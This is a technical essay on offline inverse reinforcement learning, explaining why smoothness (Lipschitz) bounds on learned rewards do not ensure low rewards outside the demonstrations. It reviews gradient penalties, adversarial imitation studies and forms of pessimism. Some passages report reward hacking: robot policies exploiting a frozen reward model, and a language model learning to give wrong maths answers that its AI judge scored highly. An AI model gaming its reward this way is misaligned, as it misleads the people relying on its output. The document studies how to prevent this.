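# Why a Lipschitz bound on a learned reward does not make it pessimistic outside the data

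## Learning a reward from fixed demonstrations

Offline inverse reinforcement learning (offline IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that scores how well a task is going, from a fixed dataset of demonstrations. Engineers use it when nobody can write a good reward function by hand but there are recordings of people or machines doing the task. They fit a function that scores the demonstrated behaviour highly, then train a controller to score well on it. "Offline" means that the system learns only from the recordings, without acting in its environment.

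Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) give a typical example in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. They taught a simulated Jaco robot arm an insertion task using 8,000 recorded episodes, each with 400 steps of small camera images. They treated 189 of these episodes as demonstrations and the rest as behaviour of unknown quality. They trained a neural network to score images from the demonstrations above images from the rest, labelled every recorded step with the network's score, and trained the arm's controller on the labelled recordings. Given enough unlabelled episodes, the controller reached expert level.

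The method can work, but the network gives a score to any image, including images unlike anything in the 8,000 episodes, such as the part wedged at an odd angle or the gripper hiding the hole from the camera. A natural precaution is to force the reward to be smooth, so that similar images get similar scores. Does that make it safe to optimise the reward in states nobody demonstrated?

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the learned reward can change as states become less like the demonstrations, but the reward can still either rise or fall. Ensuring low rewards in undemonstrated states requires either an additional training component or an assumption about the true reward.

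### From demonstrations to a policy

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the arm's joints and of the part. An action a is what the controller does next. The controller itself is a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function r assigns a number to each state and action, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

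J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation is over the trajectories that π produces. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps adds about 0.37 to the return, while a reward of 0.1 at every step forever adds up to 10. A modest error in the reward can therefore become a large error in the return if the arm can stay where the error is.

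Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a policy. Offline IRL has to learn the reward first. Here r* is the true reward, which the demonstrator was acting on, and r̂ is the learned reward, which the network computes. The first step fits r̂ to the data, and the second trains a policy to maximise return under r̂. Żołna and colleagues ran the steps in sequence. So did Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) in *TROFI*, but they learned the reward from human preferences instead of demonstrations. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, alternate between the steps, updating the reward once and the policy once in each round.

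Fixed demonstrations do not determine a unique reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the set of rewards that explain the same behaviour the feasible set, and point out that its members may lead to different policies in a new setting. The set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy, including the expert's, is optimal under it. Two rewards in the set can also match on every recorded step but differ everywhere else.

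### Support, and why training leaves it

The support of a dataset is the region of states and actions that the data cover, and anything outside it is off-support. In a small problem with a finite list of states, the support is the list of state-action pairs that occur in the recordings. With camera images, hardly any state occurs twice, so the support has no sharp boundary, and whether a new image is covered depends on which recorded images count as near it. The support can also be very narrow, as in *SR-Reward* (2025), which uses only expert demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues also had thousands of other episodes, including failures.

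The data constrain r̂ on their support, but outside it the values are whatever the network's architecture and training happen to produce. *For SALE* (2023) studies value functions, which are networks that predict returns, and describes the value of an unseen state-action pair as "effectively a guess". A reward network scores single steps instead, but its output for an unseen pair is also effectively a guess.

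A wrong reward estimate does no harm unless training uses it. Żołna and colleagues used r̂ only to label steps already in the recordings, and their policy stayed near the data because it learned by copying the recorded actions that looked better than its own. Errors in r̂ are a much greater risk when training evaluates r̂ on new states, for example in a simulator or a learned model of the environment.

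Training a policy on r̂ can lead it off the support. A policy must act differently from the recordings to do better than them, so Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions. The new policy then visits new states, where a network fitted to the old ones may be wrong. They add that the maximisation itself is a subtler cause. Training compares behaviours by their return under r̂ and moves the policy towards the highest. The space off-support is vast, and the policy could move towards any part of it where r̂ is high by accident.

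Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give an example of this selection's effect in *Dream2Reward*. They froze Robo-Dopamine, a reward model that judges a robot's progress through its task from images, and trained policies against it to close a microwave in a simulator. Training ran for 300,000 steps with five random seeds. The model's reward rose during training, but the success rate did not. The fifth of the checkpoints that the model scored highest had a true success rate of 0.5%. With their own reward, which compares each movement with a predicted successful one, the same measure was 100%.

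Recordings from real robots suggest a mechanism. Many failed attempts reached a state that looked nearly finished before the arm dropped the object or stalled, and the progress-based scores often stayed high afterwards. The microwave experiment does not separate unfamiliar states from familiar ones that the model misjudged, so it is evidence about optimising a flawed reward in general. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the off-support case, in which a policy may leave the demonstrated distribution and exploit correlations that held only inside it. That paper learns rewards from 30 demonstrations per task.

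### Why high errors cost more than low ones

Suppose the demonstrated way of inserting the part has a true return of 10, and r̂ estimates it correctly. Suppose the arm could also do a thousand other things, each with a true return of 2. If r̂ assigns 999 of them a return of −50, these errors do no harm, because training should avoid those behaviors anyway. But if r̂ assigns the remaining one a return of 11, training will select it, and the true return will be 2 instead of 10.

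Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a general form of this. Let f be the true objective and f̂ the proxy that training maximises. Let x* be the best option under f, and x̂* the best under f̂. Then the regret, meaning the true value lost by choosing x̂*, obeys

f(x*) − f(x̂*) ≤ inf over x of ( [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] ) + sup over x of ( f̂(x) − f(x) ).

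In offline IRL, the options are policies, f is the return under r*, and f̂ is the return under r̂. The infimum is small if the proxy does not underestimate at least one good policy by much, and demonstrations usually provide such a policy. The supremum is the largest overestimate among all policies, so it is small only if the proxy overestimates none of them by much. In the example above, the bracketed sum is 10 − f̂(x), which is lowest at the overrated option, so the infimum is 10 − 11 = −1. The supremum is 11 − 2 = 9, so the bound is 8, which equals the arm's loss.

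Underestimates can also lose reward. If one of the thousand alternatives were really worth 15 and r̂ assigned it 1, the arm would keep to the demonstrated behaviour and forgo 5. But that loss can be no larger than the gap in reward between the demonstrations and the best possible behaviour, while an overestimate can lead the arm to do something far worse than anything in the data.

Buckman and colleagues argue that the bad case is close to the normal one. Bad policies far outnumber good ones, and any realistic dataset contains little information about most of them. A proxy will therefore overrate some policies, and those are likely to be bad. This is a plausibility argument, not a theorem, though they can point to widespread overestimation on the standard benchmarks.

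The learner can overestimate its best option even if its errors don't lean high on average. For any set of noisy scores, the expected maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the expectations, a fact known as the optimizer's curse. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a small example. From a starting state, a move to the right ends the episode with reward 0. A move to the left leads to a second state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, so going left is a mistake. Yet if there are ten such actions and the learner has tried each once, the highest reward it sees will average about 1.4. With a hundred actions, it will average about 2.4.

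### Reward extrapolation error

The offline IRL literature calls the resulting problem reward extrapolation error. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which presents an algorithm of the same name for making a learned reward conservative, defines this error as a learned reward's failure to explain the task correctly in unseen situations, which misguides the agent. The paper attributes the error to demonstrations that cover only part of the state space and to networks flexible enough to represent almost any function elsewhere. The problem is worse because no reward signal supervises the learning and many rewards explain the same behaviour. Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem with value functions, but its recorded rewards are genuine, whereas in offline IRL even the rewards on the data's support are inferred.

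Park (2025) writes in *BiCQL-ML* that existing IRL methods often overestimate rewards for unseen actions. Given the asymmetry above, a designer should worry even where overestimates and underestimates are equally common.

A learned reward can fit the data well and still produce a bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But they also proved that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward with that error can produce a policy with large regret. Similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for straying from a reference policy. This can happen because expected error is an average over the data distribution. A state that appears once in a million samples and has an error of 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the average,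 but a policy that learns to reach that state can spend the whole episode there.

Zeng and colleagues have a more encouraging result on a different test. They showed that transition data covering only the region the expert visits are enough to find a reward that explains the expert's behaviour nearly as well as the best available one. But this test measures the likelihood of the expert's own trajectories, and overrating a state the expert never approached may not affect that likelihood.

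### What fresh interaction would change

If the system could act while it learned, further training would correct many of these errors. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), for example, trains a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and turns its output into a reward. Suppose the discriminator overrates some odd posture of the arm. The policy drifts towards that posture, so the next batch of trajectories contains it. The discriminator then trains on those trajectories as examples of non-expert behaviour, and the posture's score falls. This correction uses only the policy's trajectories and the demonstrations, so it doesn't require observing r*.

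*OLLIE* (Yue, Hua and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of such data on policies that were trained offline and then trained further with GAIL. With an untrained discriminator, performance dropped at the start because the reward was close to random where the policies went. Updating the discriminator first on more than 100 trajectories collected with those policies removed the problem. New data can correct the reward model only if it is trained on them. The microwave policies acted in their simulator for 300,000 steps, but the reward model stayed frozen, so none of that experience corrected it.

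Levine and colleagues cite a result from earlier work on imitation about a policy that learns from correct action labels and errs at a rate ε on states like those in its training data. With fixed data, the best possible guarantee over an episode of H steps allows C + H²ε mistakes, where C is a constant. If the learner can also run its policy and get correct labels for the states it reaches, the guarantee improves to C + Hε. For an episode of 400 steps and an error rate of one in ten thousand, H²ε is 16 and Hε is 0.04. With fixed data, one mistake can take the policy to states unlike those in its training data, where the error rate no longer holds and more mistakes follow.

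Often the policy cannot interact with the environment during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reasons: a robot cannot safely crash thousands of times, and a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments. If the learned reward r̂ overrates a state outside the demonstrations, that state never enters the training data, and training longer on the same demonstrations gives no evidence against the high score. The designer therefore has to decide how to keep r̂ low outside the data before optimizing the policy against it.

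## What a Lipschitz bound says and how training imposes it

A designer who has only the demonstrations can still require r̂ to be smooth, because smoothness is a property of the network and needs no new data. The usual formal version is the Lipschitz condition. Let x stand for an input to the reward network, meaning a state together with an action, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between two inputs. Then r̂ meets the condition with constant L if

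|r̂(x) − r̂(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of r̂, written L̂, and a slope bound requires L̂ to stay below a set value. Suppose L̂ is 2 and the network gives a demonstrated position of the robot arm a reward of 5. A position at distance 0.5 must then get a reward between 4 and 6, and a position at distance 3 can get anything between −1 and 11. Most methods below use Euclidean distance between input vectors for d, and the same network would have a different L̂ under another choice of d.

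For a differentiable function, the condition amounts to a limit on the length of the gradient. The gradient ∇r̂(x) lists how fast r̂ changes along each input coordinate, and its length ‖∇r̂(x)‖ is the slope in the steepest direction. The change in r̂ along a straight line from x to x′ is therefore at most the largest gradient length on that line times the distance. If the input space contains the straight line between any two of its points, L̂ is the largest gradient length anywhere in the space. Many networks have kinks where no gradient exists, but the kinks fill a negligible part of the space and the result still holds.

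A learned reward can be accurate and still have the wrong slope. If it equals the true reward plus 0.01·sin(1000x), its error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is wrong by up to 10. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) measures the practical effect in a method that uses the reward's gradient to infer hidden constraints from demonstrations. On a simulated running robot with an obstacle, constraint violations averaged 133.5 when the reward network was trained only to match reward values, and 51.1 when an extra training term matched its gradient to the true one. Offline IRL cannot use that term because the gradient of r* is unknown. A slope bound needs less information, but it limits only the gradient's length, not its direction.

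### Global and local bounds

The inequality above is global, since it covers every pair of inputs. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) also defines a local version. A function is locally k-Lipschitz over a set of points if each point in the set has some neighbourhood on which the inequality holds with constant k. *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness* (Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) compares each point with every point in a ball of fixed radius r around it.

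A Lipschitz bound that holds within a small distance r of every point in the space also holds globally. The line between two distant inputs can be split into steps shorter than r. The function changes by at most L times the length of each step, so it changes by at most L times the full distance between the inputs. This argument fails if the bound doesn't hold around some points. If two demonstrations are at 0 and 10 on a line, and the slope of r̂ stays below 1 within a distance of 1 from each, the reward can still climb to 1,000 between 1 and 9 and come back down.

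### Penalties and normalised networks

Most of the techniques for imposing a bound come from generative adversarial networks, which train a generator of images against a network that scores them. One variant, the Wasserstein GAN, needs a scoring network with slope at most 1. Its inventors first got a rough bound by clipping every weight to a fixed interval. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the gradient penalty that replaced clipping, which acts on the network's input–output behaviour instead of its weights. For a network g, a target slope k and a penalty weight λ, the two-sided version adds this term to the training loss:

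λ · E[ (‖∇g(x)‖ − k)² ]

The one-sided version is

λ · E[ max(0, ‖∇g(x)‖ − k)² ]

Both expectations are taken over input points, and the designer chooses how to sample them. With λ = 10 and k = 1, a slope of 3 gives a penalty of 40 under either version. A slope of 0.2 gives a penalty of 6.4 under the two-sided version and zero under the one-sided version, so the two-sided penalty also makes flat places steeper. The one-sided penalty fits the Lipschitz condition better, but Blondé and colleagues found that the two gave similar results in imitation learning.

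Neither version guarantees the bound, even at the sampled points, because each is an average that is traded off against the rest of the loss. In the example above, if one sampled point in a thousand has a slope of 11, it adds only 1 to the loss, and training will keep that slope if it improves the fit by more than that. Points that training never samples add nothing to the loss. Memarian and colleagues widen the coverage by searching around each sampled state for the small perturbation that changes the network's output most, then penalising that change. They want a policy that tolerates noisy sensors, so covering a ball around each sampled state is enough.

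Spectral normalisation limits the Lipschitz constant by rescaling each layer's weights. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which can stretch a vector by at most the matrix's largest singular value. Dividing the matrix by that value gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. The constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so a stack of these layers has a constant of at most 1 if the slopes of its activation functions are also at most 1. This bound holds at every input, including inputs unlike anything in the data. Implementations estimate the singular value with a few steps of an iterative method, so the actual constant can rise slightly above 1 during training.

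The product of the layers' constants can also greatly overestimate how steep the network is. If one layer shrinks the directions that the previous layer preserved, the network is much flatter than the bound permits, and may be too flat to fit the data. Some networks that are 1-Lipschitz by construction avoid much of this loss by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, and activations that sort values in small groups instead of squashing them. These networks can reach a slope of 1, and their bound still holds everywhere. This is a real advantage over a gradient penalty when a policy may move far from the demonstrations, because the penalty only encourages the bound at points sampled during training.

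### From the discriminator to the reward

In adversarial imitation, the penalty usually applies to a discriminator D, whose output between 0 and 1 is the estimated probability that an input came from the expert. The reward is then some function of D, and its slope can be much larger. By the chain rule, −log(1 − D) has the slope of D divided by 1 − D, and log D has the slope of D divided by D itself. A third common reward, log D − log(1 − D), has the sum of those two slopes. If D has a slope of 1, the rewards have these slopes:

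| Value of D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 100 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

None of the three rewards has a bounded slope over the full range of D. Blondé and colleagues argue that −log(1 − D) is still safe in their setting. An untrained agent's behaviour scores near 0, and as the agent improves its score should approach 0.5, where the discriminator can no longer tell it from the expert. Over that range the reward is at most twice as steep as D. The reward log D is steepest near 0, where the agent starts, which they give as the reason it performed badly for them.

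The argument depends on the agent producing behavior that the discriminator can't easily distinguish from the demonstrations. A discriminator trained once on a fixed dataset may separate the demonstrations from everything else almost perfectly, so D is near 1 around them. The policy is supposed to stay in that region, but the slope of a reward of −log(1 − D) there can be a hundred times the Lipschitz bound on D.

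Bounding the slope of the logit instead of D solves the problem. The logit h is the unrestricted number that a discriminator normally computes before converting it to a value between 0 and 1 with D = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). The slope of −log(1 − D) is D times the slope of h, the slope of log D is (1 − D) times the slope of h, and the third reward, log D − log(1 − D), equals h. All three rewards are therefore at most as steep as h, so spectral normalisation of the layers that produce h also bounds the reward's slope. A gradient penalty on D does not.

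*Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2025) gets the same benefit from a different formula. It trains a non-negative function h to be low on the expert's behaviour and high on the agent's, and uses exp(−h) as the reward. The function h is designed to have a slope of at most 1. The reward's slope is, in size, exp(−h) times the slope of h, and because h is never negative, that factor is at most 1, so the reward is never steeper than h. The paper uses the bound so that the largest achievable gap between h's averages on agent and expert data equals the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. This purpose is unrelated to caution. The method learned to control a simulated humanoid, and some of its tasks used as few as 20 expert transitions.

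### What the penalty did for imitation

The best-known evidence for smooth learned rewards is the 2020 study by Blondé and colleagues. They trained agents on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, from a pendulum on a cart to a humanoid with 376 state dimensions. By default, each agent had ten demonstrations, each thinned to about 50 steps, and each experiment used five base random seeds. Their method was an off-policy form of GAIL, which stores and reuses old experience. It also learns a value function by fitting it partly to its own predictions for later states, which is called bootstrapping.

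The agents came close to expert level with a gradient penalty and collected barely any reward without one. The difference was large on every task except the pendulum. Spectral normalisation without the penalty helped only slightly. Adding randomised labels for the expert's data helped considerably more, but still left the agents far below the expert. Spectral normalisation gives a bound that holds everywhere, so it should have worked best if the strength of the guarantee were what mattered.

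On-policy training, which learns only from the current policy's trajectories, did not need the penalty. Agents reached peak performance without it on most of the five tasks tested, and on Ant and HalfCheetah they reached it sooner without the penalty. The penalty sped up learning on Hopper and Walker2d and gave the best performance on the humanoid. Blondé and colleagues explain the difference from off-policy training by bootstrapping. A discriminator that overfits puts narrow peaks in the reward at the expert's data points, bootstrapping copies the peaks into the value function, and training pushes the policy toward them. Summing rewards over a whole trajectory dilutes the peaks. On this account, the penalty makes the reward easier to learn from.

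They also varied where the penalty applied. One version sampled points on straight lines between the agent's stored behaviour and the expert's. Two others added random noise, one to the expert's points and the other to the agent's. Sampling on the lines worked best. To measure how well the bound held, they gave each action the trained policy took a score of exp(−max(0, ‖∇D‖ − k)²), which is 1 if the bound holds and falls to 0.37 if the gradient norm exceeds k by 1. The score stayed close to 1 with sampling on the lines, settled between 0.1 and 0.7 with added noise, depending on the task, and was near 0 with no penalty.

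The penalty weight mattered just as much. In a sweep from 0.001 to 10, the score was usually near 0 at the lowest weight, reached or approached 1 at a weight of 1, and was 1 at a weight of 10. Higher scores went with higher returns, which the paper takes as further support for smoothness. But it measures the score only on the policy's own path, and the lines sampled for the penalty always had one end in the agent's recent behaviour. The penalised region therefore moved with the agent, so these scores are no evidence about the slope anywhere else.

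### From reward slopes to value slopes

The policy acts on a value function, so the study also asked how smooth the value is if the reward is smooth. Let Q(s, a) be the discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and let δ be the slope bound on the reward. Suppose the environment and policy are deterministic, and a small change in the current state and action changes the next state and action by at most M times as much. The reward k steps ahead then has a slope of at most M^k · δ with respect to the present. Discounting and adding gives

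slope of Q ≤ δ · (1 + γM + γ²M² + …) = δ / (1 − γM), provided that γM < 1.

Blondé and colleagues published a tighter bound, δ/√(1 − γ²C), where C corresponds to M². It is too tight because their derivation squares the sum and then drops the products of different terms. If the state never changes, the reward depends only on the state, and γ = 0.9, then the value is ten times the reward. Its slope can therefore be 10δ, but their formula allows only 2.3δ. Memarian and colleagues bound the slope with respect to the state by a geometric sum like the one above. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) does the same for the action. Both bounds include an extra factor of √N for N input coordinates.

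The practical lesson of the 2020 study still holds after the correction, and is stronger. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, the value can be a hundred times steeper than the reward. With M = 1.02, the sum diverges and there is no finite bound. Blondé and colleagues call this compounding variations. A robot about to fall over is a natural example, since a slight push decides what follows. They also propose multiplying the reward by a factor of at most 1. They call this "pessimistic", and it shrinks these slopes in proportion.

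### A larger study

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested the same question on a much larger scale. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices, including seven ways to regularise the discriminator. Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty came slightly behind, level with dropout and weight decay, two standard regularisers that no one designed to control slopes. (Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero.)

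On the four easiest tasks, which included Ant and HalfCheetah, agents got excellent results with no explicit regulariser. That contradicts the claim that off-policy imitation needs a slope penalty. A low learning rate may partly explain these results. Unregularised discriminators did best at a rate of 10⁻⁶, less than a hundredth of the agent's best rate, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow learning acts as a regulariser. Regularisation mattered more on the humanoid and on tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand, and more with demonstrations from humans than from a trained agent. The reward log D was only a little worse than the others, so its steepness near 0 is not always as damaging as the earlier results suggested.

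Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022) replied in the journal version of their paper that dropout and weight decay also limit the Lipschitz constant, though indirectly. They are probably right that a useful discriminator must not become too steep. But if nearly every regulariser counts as a slope bound, the two studies together show only that regularising the discriminator in some way helps on hard tasks, and that an explicit penalty is one way to do it.

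### Why this success does not carry over to fixed data

Agents with a smooth reward reached expert level, and in one study agents without one learned almost nothing. But every agent in these experiments kept acting in its environment, and the discriminator kept training on the agent's behavior, labelled as non-expert. As always in GAIL, that training lowers the reward of overrated states once the agent reaches them. The experiments therefore don't show whether a smooth reward is safe offline, where it isn't corrected in this way.

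The labels also explain why the reward led the agents towards the expert. Blondé and colleagues credit the sampled lines with creating a gentle path of rising rewards from the agent to the expert. The penalty made the path gentle, but the rewards rose along it because training pushed D down at the agent's end and up at the expert's end. Orsini and colleagues found it best to draw the non-expert examples from as large a store of the agent's past behaviour as possible. An offline dataset may also contain non-expert behaviour, like the unlabelled episodes of the insertion task, but the dataset is fixed, so it gains no new examples where the policy goes next.

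The 2020 study included one reward that was never corrected during policy training. Random expert distillation trains a network on the demonstrations alone, then freezes it before the policy starts learning. Agents with this reward learned to stay upright until the time limit but improved little after that, because once they roughly resembled the expert, their rewards were all almost the same. *Noise-Guided Transport* attributes the method's weakness to learning entirely offline and only from positive examples. This comparison is suggestive, but it does not test smoothness because Blondé and colleagues did not apply the gradient penalty to the frozen reward.

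The closest offline evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who put a one-sided gradient penalty on the value function. They mixed expert recordings with recordings of random behaviour and found that a standard offline method collapsed as its value function became extremely steep. On a simulated walker with 30% random data, the standard method scored 14 and their modified version scored 104, where 100 is roughly expert level. However, their version used recorded rewards, and the gradient penalty kept the value function usable but did not keep the policy near the data. A separate term did that by holding the policy close to the recorded actions, and they relaxed it only for actions that looked poor. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) also combines smoothness with a second component, subtracting a penalty that grows with distance from the data to obtain a lower bound on value.

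### Flatness in the policy's parameters

"Gradient regularisation" has a different meaning in recent work on language models. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a language model against an imperfect reward, such as another model's judgement of its answers. If φ stands for the trained model's parameters and J(φ) for its expected reward, they maximise

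J(φ) − γ · ‖∇_φ J(φ)‖²,

where γ is now a penalty weight and not a discount factor. The gradient measures how the expected reward changes when the policy's parameters change. A slope bound on r̂ concerns how the reward changes when its input changes. Their penalty leaves the reward model exactly as it was and steers the policy towards flat regions of J, where small changes to the parameters make little difference.

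In their experiments, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with a language model as judge. Without regularisation, the model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% as it learned to give wrong answers that the judge scored highly. With the gradient term, accuracy rose to 67.8%, compared with 55.5% for the usual penalty on moving away from the original model.

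Their theory connects the two kinds of smoothness only under assumptions that language models do not meet, including continuous actions and a policy with Gaussian noise. Under those assumptions, a flat maximum in the parameters limits how steep the reward can be around the policy's typical action. They also assume that the true reward is Lipschitz, which requires a distance between answers, and they acknowledge that this is hard to define for text.

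The last step of the argument applies to any learned reward. Suppose r* has a slope of at most 1, and r̂ differs by 3 between two inputs at distance 1. The true rewards differ by at most 1, so r̂ must be wrong by at least 1 on one of the two inputs. A slope steeper than r* allows therefore proves that r̂ is wrong somewhere, but a flat r̂ can still be equally wrong over a whole region. Ackermann and colleagues never saw their method settle on a flat but incorrect maximum, but they warn that if a reward has one, the penalty could cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would make the training look healthy.

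## What pessimism says and what it is measured against

A flat reward can be wrong over a whole region, so a designer also needs a condition on how high r̂ is where the data end. Researchers call such conditions pessimism, but the word covers at least four different requirements. Below, J(π; r) is the expected return of policy π under reward r.

- (a) Pointwise pessimism: the learned reward is at or below the true one at every input, r̂(x) ≤ r*(x).
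- (b) Relative pessimism: every off-support input scores below every supported input.
- (c) Value pessimism: the estimated return of every policy is at or below its true return, Ĵ(π) ≤ J(π; r*).
- (d) Worst-case pessimism: training looks at each policy's lowest return over all rewards consistent with the data, and chooses the policy for which this is highest.

Pointwise and relative pessimism often disagree. Suppose the demonstrated states truly earn 1 and r̂ scores them correctly. An unseen state could then look like any of these:

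| True reward | Learned reward | Pointwise | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | holds | fails |
| −10 | 0 | fails | holds |
| 0.5 | 0 | holds | holds |
| 0 | 5 | fails | fails |

If r̂ gives 8 to a state worth 10, the policy correctly heads for that state. But if r̂ gives 0 to an unseen state worth −10, the policy can learn a worse action when outcomes are uncertain, even though r̂ ranks that state below the demonstrated ones. Suppose a careful grip always leads to a demonstrated state worth 1, while a fast grip has a 60% chance of leading to a demonstrated state worth 2 and a 40% chance of leading to the unseen state. The fast grip averages 1.2 under r̂, so the policy learns to use it, although its true average is −2.8.

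### From low rewards to low returns

Pointwise pessimism yields value pessimism if training computes returns with the true dynamics. The probabilities and discounts that weight the rewards are never negative, so lowering rewards cannot raise the return. If training uses a learned model of the environment instead, the estimated return can exceed the true return even when r̂ equals r*. Suppose inserting the part earns 1 and a push works half the time. If the model predicts that a push always works, the estimated return is 1 and the true return is 0.5.

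Value pessimism removes the dangerous term from the regret bound of Buckman and colleagues, the largest overestimate among all policies. It does not make the estimate useful, though. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learned reward of −1,000 everywhere is pointwise pessimistic and says nothing about what to do. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore add a second condition, that r̂ is accurate about at least one good policy. Suppose r̂ is at or below r* everywhere, and the two agree to within ε on the return of an optimal policy π*. Let π̂ be a policy within ε′ of the best return under r̂. Then

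J(π̂; r*) ≥ J(π̂; r̂) ≥ J(π*; r̂) − ε′ ≥ J(π*; r*) − ε − ε′.

The first step uses pointwise pessimism, the second uses the quality of the training, and the third uses the accuracy of r̂ on π*, so the argument does not require r̂ to be accurate on bad policies.

Worst-case pessimism also yields value pessimism if the set of rewards under consideration contains r*, because the lowest return over that set cannot exceed the return under r*. Worst-case pessimism can be less cautious than taking the lowest reward at each input separately. Suppose a demonstrated state earns 1, and the data show that one of two unseen states earns 5 and the other 0, but not which is which. The lowest possible reward in each unseen state is 0, so a learner that uses those values stays with the demonstrations and gets 1. A policy that visits each unseen state half the time gets 2.5 whichever reward is true, so worst-case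 pessimism selects that policy.

Offline reinforcement learning methods use several of these kinds of pessimism. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares an algorithm that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty with one that optimises a policy's worst performance over a set of environment models. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) trains the value function to be lower in states outside the data, which is relative pessimism applied to values. In that paper, subtracting an uncertainty term from the value function after training was not pessimistic enough.

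*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. Pessimism also isn't always the best choice. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) cites a result for bandits, which are problems with a single decision and no later states. Greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules all achieve the best possible worst-case guarantee there, and each can outperform the others on particular problems.

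### Demonstrations do not fix the level

Pointwise pessimism compares r̂ with r*, but demonstrations do not determine the overall level of r*. If every episode lasts H steps, adding a constant c to every reward adds cH to the undiscounted return of every policy. The same policies remain optimal, the demonstrations fit just as well, and the slopes do not change. For example, if r̂ is 1 below r* everywhere, it is pointwise pessimistic. Adding 3 puts it 2 above r* everywhere, and we cannot distinguish the two versions using demonstrations or a slope bound. Relative pessimism is unaffected by the shift because it compares values of r̂ only with each other.

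The ambiguity is larger than one constant. Zhao and colleagues use a classical formula that generates all the rewards that explain an expert's behaviour:

r(s, a) = −A(s, a) · [1 if the expert never takes a in s, otherwise 0] + V(s) − E[V(s′)].

Here s′ is the next state, A is any non-negative function, and V is any function of the state and the time step. A sets how much worse each undemonstrated action is. V can be chosen this freely because its terms cancel along a trajectory. Each step subtracts the expected V of the next state, and the next step adds it back. Raising V in one state raises the rewards there and lowers the rewards for entering it. The level of the rewards can therefore be set separately in each state without contradicting the demonstrations.

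This means the worst-case rule cannot rank policies. If rewards can take any value, subtracting ever larger constants from them lowers every policy's return without limit. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, all policies still tie, because a reward of −1 everywhere also explains the demonstrations and gives every policy the lowest possible return.

Measuring each policy against the expert removes the constant. The rule then maximises the lowest value of J(π; r) − J(π_E; r) over the rewards r in the set, where π_E is the expert's policy. Every reward in the set makes the expert optimal, so this difference is never positive, and it is zero for the expert's policy. Without further assumptions about r*, worst-case pessimism therefore reduces to copying the expert.

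### When the episode can end early

The level affects behaviour directly if the agent can end the episode. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, includes a task that isolates this effect. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. It should continue in the version where every reward is +1 and stop in the version where every reward is −1. The two reward functions differ only by a constant, and both have a slope of zero.

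Many implementations of imitation learning assign a value of zero to the state after an episode ends, whatever the level of the learned reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the result survival bias when rewards are always positive and termination bias when they are always negative. Of the common discriminator rewards, −log(1 − D) leads to survival bias because it is always positive, and log D leads to termination bias because it is always negative.

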